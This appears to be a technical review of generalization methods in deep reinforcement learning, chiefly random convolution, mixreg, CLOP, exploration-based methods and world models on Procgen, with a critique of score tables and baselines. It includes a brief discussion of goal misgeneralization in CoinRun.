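Averaging ratios to PPO's score exaggerates gains in games where PPO does badly. About half of UCB-DrAC's average improvement comes from BigFish and Dodgeball, where it more than doubled small PPO scores. The medians in the table better represent a typical game, with mixreg about 6% above PPO and Rand-FM about 8% below.

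### Errors and unequal treatment

In the February 2021 version of the paper, PPO scores 11.7 on new Dodgeball levels and 4.2 on the training levels. The 11.7 is almost certainly a misprint for 1.7. With 1.7, UCB-DrAC's average is about 138, close to the printed 139.7, whereas with 11.7 it would be 123.

Other oddities are harder to explain away. Alongside Rand-FM, Raileanu and colleagues tested IBAC-SNI, which adds noise inside the network and limits how much information its features can carry. The two methods work quite differently, yet their scores go wrong in the same places. (The PPO entry for Dodgeball below includes the correction.)

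| Game | PPO, training → new | Rand-FM, training → new | IBAC-SNI, training → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 0.6 | 19.1 → 0.8 |
| BossFight | 8.5 → 7.7 | 5.6 → 1.7 | 7.9 → 1.0 |
| Chaser | 4.9 → 5.0 | 2.8 → 1.4 | 3.1 → 1.3 |
| Dodgeball | 4.2 → 1.7 | 4.3 → 0.5 | 9.4 → 1.4 |
| Plunder | 6.0 → 5.0 | 5.5 → 3.0 | 6.0 → 2.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 → 24.7 | 26.3 → 8.8 | 26.7 → 4.9 |
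| Heist | 7.1 → 2.4 | 6.0 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 9.8 |
| Leaper | 5.5 → 4.9 | 3.2 → 6.2 | 2.7 → 6.8 |

Heist gives 10 points for a solved level and none otherwise, so IBAC-SNI's scores would mean that it solved 48% of its training levels and 98% of new ones, which is hard to believe. Both methods also roughly double their score on new Leaper levels, and both collapse in the same six action games. How these two baselines were run, or how their scores were entered in the table, may explain part of the pattern.

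Tuning also favoured DrAC. Raileanu and colleagues searched for DrAC's own settings but took those for Rand-FM and IBAC-SNI from earlier work on CoinRun. Rand-FM does best on CoinRun, where its score of 9.3 is the highest of any method in the detailed results. Settings chosen for each game might have narrowed its deficit on other games.

The size of those losses is therefore doubtful, but random convolution also did badly in other experiments. Laskin and colleagues found this on BigFish and StarPilot, and Wang and colleagues found it on six games under the hard protocol. Wang and colleagues compared mixreg with random convolution, Rand-FM, cropping, coloured cutout, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network) and a penalty on large weights. Mixreg beat PPO by a wide margin, and more consistently than batch normalization or the weight penalty did. The image transformations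 did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than PPO. Some of the other methods did help on StarPilot, and adding mixreg to them raised the score further.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues left out Rand-FM's averaging over ten kernels at test time, which probably lowered its scores only slightly because their agents sampled their actions. Random convolution and cutout had a bigger disadvantage because both came from RAD's code, which has a mismatched importance ratio. Rand-FM does not have this problem, so including it makes the comparison fairer. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of cropping because RAD's released code cut a 64 × 64 window out of a 64 × 64 image, which changes nothing. The good crop scores from Laskin and colleagues therefore presumably came from different code.

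### Why random convolution loses points here

Poorer training accounts for only part of the loss. In the six action games where Rand-FM collapsed, its scores averaged 79% of PPO's in training and 32% on new levels. Poorer training fits the Chaser result best, since Rand-FM reached only 57% of PPO's score there even in training. On StarPilot, Rand-FM trained nearly as well as PPO but lost two thirds of its score on new levels.

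A second possibility is that random convolution destroys colour cues the agent needs. The results from Laskin and colleagues allow a rough check, because greyscale and colour jitter also disturb colour. On BigFish with 200 levels, all three augmentations cut PPO's score by at least half. The rules of BigFish depend on size, not colour, but colour may well help an agent find its own fish. On StarPilot with 200 levels, greyscale and jitter left the score where it was, while random convolution nearly halved it. Lost colour is therefore not the main problem in StarPilot, although RAD converts only some images to grey, so the agent still saw colour part of the time. Random convolution also changes texture and can wipe out the contrast between a small object, such as a bullet in StarPilot, and its background.

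The third explanation is that there was little to gain, because the agent already sees nearly all the artwork in 200 levels. The clearest evidence is that DrAC with random convolution matched or beat PPO in three ordinary Procgen games, but nearly doubled its score when Ko and Ok trained on one background and tested on others. A shortage of new artwork can explain why random convolution fails to help on ordinary Procgen levels, but not why it hurts, so the harm must come from the damage to training and to small details.

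### Swapping neighbouring features

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) introduces CLOP (channel-consistent local permutation), a layer that perturbs the network's features instead of the image. It is placed after the last convolutional layer, whose output in the IMPALA network is an 8 × 8 grid with a list of features in each cell. During training, CLOP visits the 64 cells in random order, picks a direct neighbour of each and, with probability α, swaps the two cells' entire lists. At test time, it leaves the features unchanged.

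One swap moves whatever the network detected in a cell by about an eighth of the frame. A saw is still represented as a saw, because its features move together and stay in their channels. This probably explains why CLOP works best deep in the network, whereas Lee and colleagues' random layer, which mixes the channels, worked worse the deeper they put it. Letting features jump anywhere on the grid, or moving each channel separately, made CLOP less effective, though both versions still generalized better than PPO.

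Bertoin and Rachelson apply the swaps only to the policy. They argue that overfitting the value function does no harm because PPO uses it only on states it has already collected. Grooten and Vanschoren advised the opposite for robots, perturbing only the critic, after blended images had wrecked PPO's policy updates. CLOP draws new swaps each time the network runs, so its importance ratio may not start at 1, as with blended images. But moving a few features by one cell evidently disturbs the policy much less than blending a photograph into the whole image.

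The scores below are for new levels under the easy protocol. Bertoin and Rachelson evidently copied their Rand-FM scores from Raileanu and colleagues, since the two sets are identical. The mixreg scores also appear to come from the earlier comparison, because dividing them by that comparison's PPO scores gives an average of 114, almost exactly the published figure.

| Game | PPO, DrAC comparison | Rand-FM | Mixreg | PPO, CLOP comparison | CLOP |
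|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.0 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 19.2 |
| BossFight | 7.7 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Chaser | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Climber | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| FruitBot | 26.7 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
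| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Miner | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Plunder | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| StarPilot | 24.7 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 36.1 | 40.9 |

CLOP outscores mixreg in 12 of the 16 games and Rand-FM in 12. Part of that lead comes from Bertoin and Rachelson's plain PPO, which is much stronger than the earlier one, scoring 36.1 on StarPilot against 24.7. Their PPO alone beats Rand-FM in 14 games. Mixreg's scores average 114 relative to the earlier PPO but only 100 relative to theirs, which leaves it with no average advantage. Adding mixreg to the stronger PPO might still raise scores. Only comparisons within one codebase can show what a method adds, and the best of these for mixreg are the ones Wang and colleagues ran.

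CLOP scored on average 40% higher than its own PPO baseline, but BigFish alone accounted for more than half of that gain. The median improvement was about 15%, and scores fell in CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder. CLOP also beat the usual image transformations in a separate test on three games under the hard protocol. Cutout often did worse than no augmentation in that test, much as Wang and colleagues had found.

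CLOP and random cropping both show the policy familiar things in slightly different places. New levels do the same, which may be why the two methods suit Procgen better than recolouring does. However, a shift of a few pixels or one grid cell does not create a new map. On Jumper, CLOP gained 0.2 points and cropping gained none.

### Gains without altered images

More recent improvements on Procgen have come without image augmentation. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started from VSOP, a policy-gradient method that explores by randomly switching off parts of its network. They gave the network the last eight frames instead of one and added convolutions over time as well as space, then doubled the numbers of frames and channels. After 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, the average normalized score on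 new levels was 0.64 for the largest version, up from 0.42 for the original VSOP. This cut the shortfall from the best attainable score of 1 by 38%. Scores hardly changed on Jumper and CaveFlyer, and fell on Plunder.

Using eight frames and the new convolutions did not help PPO and hurt it in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little informative experience for a larger model to use. But their PPO test kept the network at its original width, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that wider networks generalize better with PPO. They also could not separate the effect of more frames from the effect of more channels.

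Two papers from 2025 train agents in pairs. In *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), two PPO agents collect their own experience, and an added loss penalizes differences between their action probabilities. The idea is that two networks with different starting weights are unlikely to rely on the same accidental cue. With 500 hard levels for training, this improved scores on new levels in every game tested, most of all in BigFish, Dodgeball and FruitBot. The second agent doubles the amount of experience, so the paper also tested PPO with a doubled network, batch size and number of steps, and it still scored lower. However, both agents play the same 500 levels, so both could still learn a misleading cue that holds throughout those levels.

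Xie and colleagues use random convolutions only as a test. They pass each of 100 frames through 100 random networks and record the largest change in the policy. This change was much smaller for the paired agents than for PPO. The test is severe because the weights have a variance of 1. With a 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image, they enlarge typical pixel values about fivefold, far beyond anything in a Procgen level.

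*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) trains two agents that compete. Each agent has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a policy that acts on them. The loss rewards an agent for keeping its own actions steady when it receives the other's features, and for using its own features to disrupt the other's actions. Over eight hard games and three runs, the agents averaged 5.5 on new levels, compared with 2.9 for PPO. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of the difference, while CaveFlyer got slightly worse and Dodgeball stayed the same. These scores are averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast the agents learn as well as how good the final policy is. Xie and Zhang stopped at 50 million steps, a quarter of the standard hard protocol, and did not give PPO twice the experience.

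### What the gap measures

CLOP's results show that a smaller generalization gap does not always mean a higher score on new levels. In Plunder, the gap halved because the training score fell further than the score on new levels, which itself fell by 11%. In Leaper, the score on new levels rose by 41% even though the gap grew slightly. Leaper is also an exception to Bertoin and Rachelson's claim that CLOP systematically improves the gap.

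Keshari's paper of September 2026 gives a similar example, in which the gap grew with longer training while the agent became much better. On StarPilot, PPO had no measurable gap after 8 million steps and a gap of 2.1 points after 25 million, but its score on new levels rose from about 18 to about 28. The longer runs also played more copies of the game in parallel.

Keshari's remedy is to measure random play on the same levels and report it beside every gap. After 8 million steps, PPO was clearly better than random play on new levels in five of eight games. It did no better than random play in Heist, and the results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive with six runs each. Most of these agents had trained for only a third of the usual time, so fully trained agents would probably beat random play in more games.

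Some of the comparisons between methods look different when random play is included. In Heist, random play scores 3.15 on new levels, while Raileanu and colleagues' PPO scored 2.4 and UCB-DrAC 4.0. Their average counts UCB-DrAC's improvement over PPO as a 67% gain, although UCB-DrAC beat random play by less than a point. Rand-FM scored 0.6 on BigFish, below random play's 0.84, and 0.5 on Dodgeball, about the same as random play's 0.47. Unless these scores are faulty, its agents learned nothing in these two games that worked on new levels.

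Test scores also depend on how the code collects them. In the released code for RAD and mixreg, the test score is a running average over recent episodes during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. UCB-DrAC's code tests one fixed policy. Each project scores all its methods the same way, so methods can be compared within a paper, but scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. The choice of test levels can also change the conclusion when results are close. When Keshari compared two networks on Heist using three random draws of levels, the p-value for their difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

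Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. In CoinRun it scores 3.3, but an agent trained with its observations blanked out scores about 5, because always running and jumping to the right reaches the coin in half the levels. If the blind agent's score is set to 0 and a perfect score to 1, PPO's 8.5 in the 16-game comparison becomes 0.70 and Rand-FM's 9.3 becomes 0.86.

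## Test shifts that the perturbations do not reach

A random convolution gives an agent endless versions of its training levels, but they all have the same walls, hazards and physics. An agent trained on 200 levels sees only 200 layouts, however many kernels are sampled. It may still play well on other layouts, but it did not learn to do so from the perturbation.

### What the training covers

Let O be the set of all observations in the training levels and F the family of transformations, including the one that changes nothing. Training on transformed observations uses only the images in

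$$C = \{\, f(o) : o \in O,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Suppose one policy plays perfectly on every image in C, and a second policy agrees with it on C but plays badly everywhere else. Both get the same training score and the same value for any consistency loss. Success in training is therefore evidence only about behavior on C. Whether the agent behaves sensibly outside C depends on how its network happens to extend what it has learned.

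A random convolution f does not change the layout m(o) of the level that o comes from, so m(f(o)) = m(o), and C contains no layout that was missing from O. The same is true of random overlay. Mixreg's blends lie outside the original levels, but blending training mazes never produces a new maze.

An agent can still succeed outside C. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, plain PPO solved 80% of new ones, presumably because a new level consists largely of familiar jumps in a new order.

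For one special kind of test, theory can say how much the missing transformations matter. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a group G of transformations that never change the right action, and an agent that trains on only a finite subgroup B. They measure the shortfall by

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\ \min_{b \in B}\ \| \psi(g) - \psi(b) \|$$

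where ψ(g) is the matrix that carries out the transformation g. In words, κ is the distance from the worst-covered transformation to the nearest one in training. They then use a theorem about the average output f̄ of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks:

$$\big|\bar f(x) - \bar f(\psi(g)x)\big| \le \kappa\, K(x)$$

Here K(x) depends on the input but not on g. Their example is a robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target. Two rotations that differ by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. With four evenly spaced training positions, the farthest test position is 45° from the nearest training position, so κ is about 0.77. With eight, κ falls to 0.39.

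The bound is an upper limit, so failure is possible but not certain when κ is large. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to random convolutions, because they don't form a group (applying two 3 × 3 kernels in succession is equivalent to applying one 5 × 5 kernel). More importantly, the theorem assumes that the right action stays the same throughout G. When a wall moves, the right action often changes, so a new layout falls outside the theory rather than being a poorly covered transformation of an old one.

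### Rotated and shifted views

A moved camera is a milder case, since the right action stays the same while everything in the image changes place. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) classes rotations and shifts as geometric, and random convolution and random overlay as photometric, meaning that they change colour and light but keep the arrangement of the pixels. A 3 × 3 kernel can move the image by at most one pixel, and only if nearly all its weight falls on one off-centre position.

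Almuzairee and colleagues extended the DMControl benchmark with rotated and shifted views and found that earlier methods largely failed on them. This had gone unnoticed because existing tests mostly changed colours and backgrounds. SVEA did badly on the new views even when its training images included strong rotations and shifts. It trains its policy only on the original images, so it relies on the shared image-processing layers to give the same output for an altered image as for the original. Those layers can learn to filter out a colour change, but a rotated robot still produces a rotated pattern of features, which the policy has never been trained on.

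Their own method, SADA, also trains the policy on altered images, while the critic that judges its actions receives the originals. It averaged 690 on the geometric tests and 658 on the photometric ones. When they altered only the policy's images, the geometric average was still 655, but the photometric average fell to 432. A transformation therefore has to reach the right part of the network, not just appear somewhere in training.

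### When colour decides the action

Rand-FM should fail, as Lee and colleagues concede, when good and bad objects differ only in colour, and the algebra of the random layer shows how complete the failure can be. Suppose a gold coin has colour g and a silver coin has colour s, and a 1 × 1 kernel has independent normal weights with variance σ². In each output channel, the two new colours are a pair of normal variables with mean zero and

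$$\text{variances } \sigma^2\|g\|^2 \text{ and } \sigma^2\|s\|^2, \qquad \text{covariance } \sigma^2\, g\cdot s$$

If g and s have the same length, swapping the coins changes none of these numbers, so nobody could tell from the two new colours which coin had been gold. The standard web colours gold and silver, (1, 0.84, 0) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), have almost the same length, at 1.31 and 1.30.

An agent has two ways out. It can compare the coins with something else in the picture. Gold resembles desert sand more than silver does, and some of that resemblance survives an average kernel, so the agent could learn to take the coin that looks more like the ground. That rule breaks as soon as the background changes. Or it can learn the colour rule from the tenth of training that uses clean images. But on average only one of Rand-FM's ten test kernels is clean. If the clean image gives the right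 coin a probability of 1 and the other nine can only guess, the average is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the share of clean images in such games. With half of them clean, the same sum gives 0.75, but in the large CoinRun test a tenth was the share that worked best on new artwork. An experimenter would have to give up some robustness to get the colour rule back.

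Lee and colleagues' test with gold and silver coins is inconclusive because the coins never moved, so the agent could use location instead of colour. Rand-FM's success there does show that an agent can handle a change of background when it has a cue other than colour. Swapping the two coins at random between episodes would have tested whether the agent could use colour.

CoinRun contains a less obvious colour code. Lee and colleagues painted two boxes in the corner of each frame, and the boxes' colours indicate the character's horizontal and vertical speed. A random convolution recolours these boxes along with everything else. Rand-FM still solved nearly all of its training levels, so randomizing a useful colour evidently does not always prevent learning. The agent either worked out its speed by comparing the boxes with other colours or managed without knowing it exactly.

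Matching colours is easier than recognizing them, because equal colours stay equal under any one kernel. Lee and colleagues argue that their method can therefore handle a DeepMind Lab puzzle in which an agent must collect coloured keys and open the doors of the same colour. They did not run the experiment, but the argument is sound for plain surfaces, even shaded ones. It is weaker for a key narrower than the kernel, because the key's new colour depends partly on the floor behind it. The results on Heist are not evidence either way, since neither Rand-FM nor PPO beat random play on its new levels.

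### A coin that is always on the right

Location can also mislead an agent in ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is at the right end of every level. An agent that has learned to get the coin earns the same reward in training as one that has learned to run to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the two by moving the coin to a random reachable place. Agents trained on standard levels often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

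Training on more levels of the same kind does not fix this. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same failure, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent got it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava on the way past. By the usual measure, the agent's training data was extremely varied, but the position of the coin never changed. Random convolutions would not have helped, because they would have recoloured the coin but left it on the right.

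A small amount of the relevant variety in training can produce broad generalization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it, although most of those positions were outside the training range. Varying the position within the last fifth was enough to make "run to the end" a poor rule, and the agents applied the better rule, going to the coin, to the rest of the level. A perturbation helps in the same way when it makes a false cue unreliable. Random convolution does this for cues based on colour and texture, but it leaves the coin's position as a usable cue.

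### Scaled states and changed dynamics

Lee and colleagues also tried a version of their method on changed dynamics in two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. The agent receives a list of physical measurements instead of an image. The random layer multiplies each measurement by its own factor instead of applying a convolution. Each factor is drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 and redrawn at every training iteration.

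| Task | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Default force, pole length and mass | Force 1–5 or 15–20; length 0.05–0.25 or 0.75–1.0; mass 0.01–0.05 or 0.5–1.0 |
| Hopper | Mass 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Mass 6, 7 or 8 |

Over three runs, the random factors improved performance in the test conditions and left training performance about the same. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that their idea applies beyond visual changes.

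The idea of a random input layer does, but the result says nothing about random convolutions on images. A simple CartPole policy pushes right whenever

$$\text{angle} + k \times \text{angular velocity} > 0$$

for some constant k. If the random layer multiplies the angle by 0.8 and the velocity by 1.2, the policy behaves as if k were one and a half times as large, and it starts to correct a swing earlier. To keep the pole up under all such draws, it needs a rule that tolerates errors of timing. Such a rule is likely to tolerate a longer pole or a stronger push too, because these also change when the cart should react. The perturbation thus rehearses something close to the test.

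Recolouring an image doesn't make the pole appear to fall faster or the cart appear to respond more weakly. To learn about changed dynamics from images, an agent would need sequences of frames in which the same action has different consequences, and filtering frames that have already been rendered cannot produce those sequences.

### Not knowing which level this is

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) uses the example of a robot zookeeper to explain a deeper difficulty with new layouts. The robot must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training rewards it for relying on the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95%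 of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was never the best choice in training.

The map contains all the information the robot needs. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read it, because many different ways of reading maps fit the few zoos it has seen. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate Markov decision process M (a full description of a task's states, actions, consequences and rewards). After training data D, some of these remain plausible, with probabilities P(M | D). A test episode is then like a game in which someone secretly draws M from this distribution and the agent must play without being told the result. They call this game the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observed Markov decision process and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are right, a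 policy's expected test return is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for this game usually needs memory, because the episode so far gives information about M. Without memory, the best policy is usually partly random.

Their simplest experiment turns the classification of clothing pictures into a game. The agent guesses the label, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose it gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Guessing the labels in order of probability loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory can do no better than guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which loses 0.8 points on average. If it always gives the likelier answer, it repeats the same mistake forever in one episode out of five. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned this kind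 of policy because its first answer was always right in training. Keshari found that agents in Miner did far better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one, which fits this account.

Invariance only makes the agent treat different pictures of the same situation alike, but gives it no reason to check, explore or try something else when the situation is unfamiliar.

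Under this theory, invariance is also enough if a single policy is best in every M that remains plausible, because the agent then needn't know which M it faces. New artwork meets this condition, because a policy that ignores artwork is right whatever the artwork is. The condition is hard to relax, since Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is best in many but not all of the plausible cases can still do very badly on average.

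*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) tested an extreme form of invariance in Procgen's Maze by hiding the walls and the goal, so that every maze looked alike. An agent with a memory, trained on 128 of these mazes, solved 85% of them but did no better than random play on new ones. It had memorized the training mazes even without visual differences between them, because such an agent can bump into walls until it recognizes which maze it is in, then follow the route it learned.

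### How far the argument goes

That experiment is a little unfair, since it also removes information that a good player would use. In the ordinary game the walls are visible, and one rule, "follow the open path to the goal", works in every maze. An agent that learned this rule would not need to explore. Ghosh and colleagues accept that their robot would learn to read maps if it trained in enough zoos, and CoinRun supports this, as its generalization gap almost vanishes with 16,000 levels. The uncertainty comes from having few levels or a network that learns slowly from them. With 200 levels the uncertainty is real, but a better network could reduce it without any exploration.

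The proofs also concern the worst case, showing that standard methods can do arbitrarily badly but not how much they lose in any actual game. The practical evidence is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. It beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. But when Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, it scored below PPO in 13, including Dodgeball.

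Their own method, ExpGen, explores more purposefully. It trains ten policies to earn reward and an eleventh, which has a memory, to see as many different images as possible. At test time the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when enough of them agree, and otherwise explores for a few steps. These are the scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC trains the policy and the value function separately and discourages features that reveal irrelevant details of a level.

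| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Exploring brings large gains in Maze and Heist, where the arrangement of walls and keys matters most and a wrong turn only wastes time. Methods based on invariance do much better in BigFish, and combining the two kinds keeps most of both advantages. This is roughly what one would expect from the theory. However, ExpGen trains eleven networks instead of one, and exploring is a poor idea where one wrong step is fatal. Zisselman and colleagues warn that it needs safeguards there.

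Zisselman and colleagues say that methods based on invariance have barely improved results on Maze, but they did not include Rand-FM, which scored 8.0 there in Raileanu and colleagues' comparison, close to ExpGen's 8.3. That score may be wrong, since several other scores for Rand-FM in the comparison look wrong. If it is right, Rand-FM may do well because it hides information from the agent during training, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest may be part of why methods that inject noise work. Rand-FM's agent plays through random kernels, some of which make walls hard to see, so it is rewarded for coping when it can't see the maze clearly. Agents trained with RAD or DrAC always play on clear images and get no such practice. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it would be worth testing.

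### Raising the table

The robot experiments in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, from November 2025, separate visual from physical changes more cleanly than Procgen can. The robots learned six tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading, by copying demonstrations. Each policy trained with at most one kind of variation, and 50 trials per task measured its success under others. These are the average success rates:

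| Change in the test | No added variation | Trained with varied lighting | Trained with varied table textures | Trained with varied camera positions | Trained with varied table heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Table texture | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Table height | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Training on varied textures raised success on new textures from 12% to 75% but lowered success on new table heights from 50% to 39%. Varying the lighting barely affected success on new heights. Only varying the table height improved it, and this changed the demonstrated movements as well as the images, because a robot must reach higher when the table is higher.

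The paper's abstract says that any form of randomization improves generalization, which is more than these figures support. Transfer was poor even between visual changes, with policies trained on varied textures doing worse under new lighting than policies trained with no added variation. These results are only indirect evidence about random convolutions in reinforcement learning, because the visual variety came from a simulator and the policies learned by imitation. But rendered textures are at least as realistic as random recolouring, so I doubt that recolouring would teach a robot to reach higher.

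### Training in a learned world model

If altering finished images cannot supply new situations, a program might generate them. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) do this in *Imagined Autocurricula* with a world model, a network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions. They trained one for each of seven Procgen games on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, played by expert, mediocre and random agents. A new agent then learned entirely inside the model's predictions. Their method, IMAC, repeats the imagined episodes from which the agent seems to have the most to learn.

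On new levels in each of the seven games, IMAC beat all six methods that learned directly from the recordings. Its scores averaged 5.0, compared with 3.9 for copying the recorded actions. When Güzel and colleagues started the imagined episodes from randomly chosen recorded frames and did not prioritize them, the average was 4.0. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from choosing which imagined episodes to train on.

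The method also creates few new layouts. Every imagined episode starts from a recorded frame of one of the 200 levels and lasts between 5 and 22 steps. In a game that scrolls, the model has to generate whatever comes into view, which may include some new terrain, but not much can appear in 22 steps. The model mainly adds the results of actions that the recorded players did not take, which recolouring cannot provide. In Heist, IMAC's score of 2.9 was still slightly below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play.
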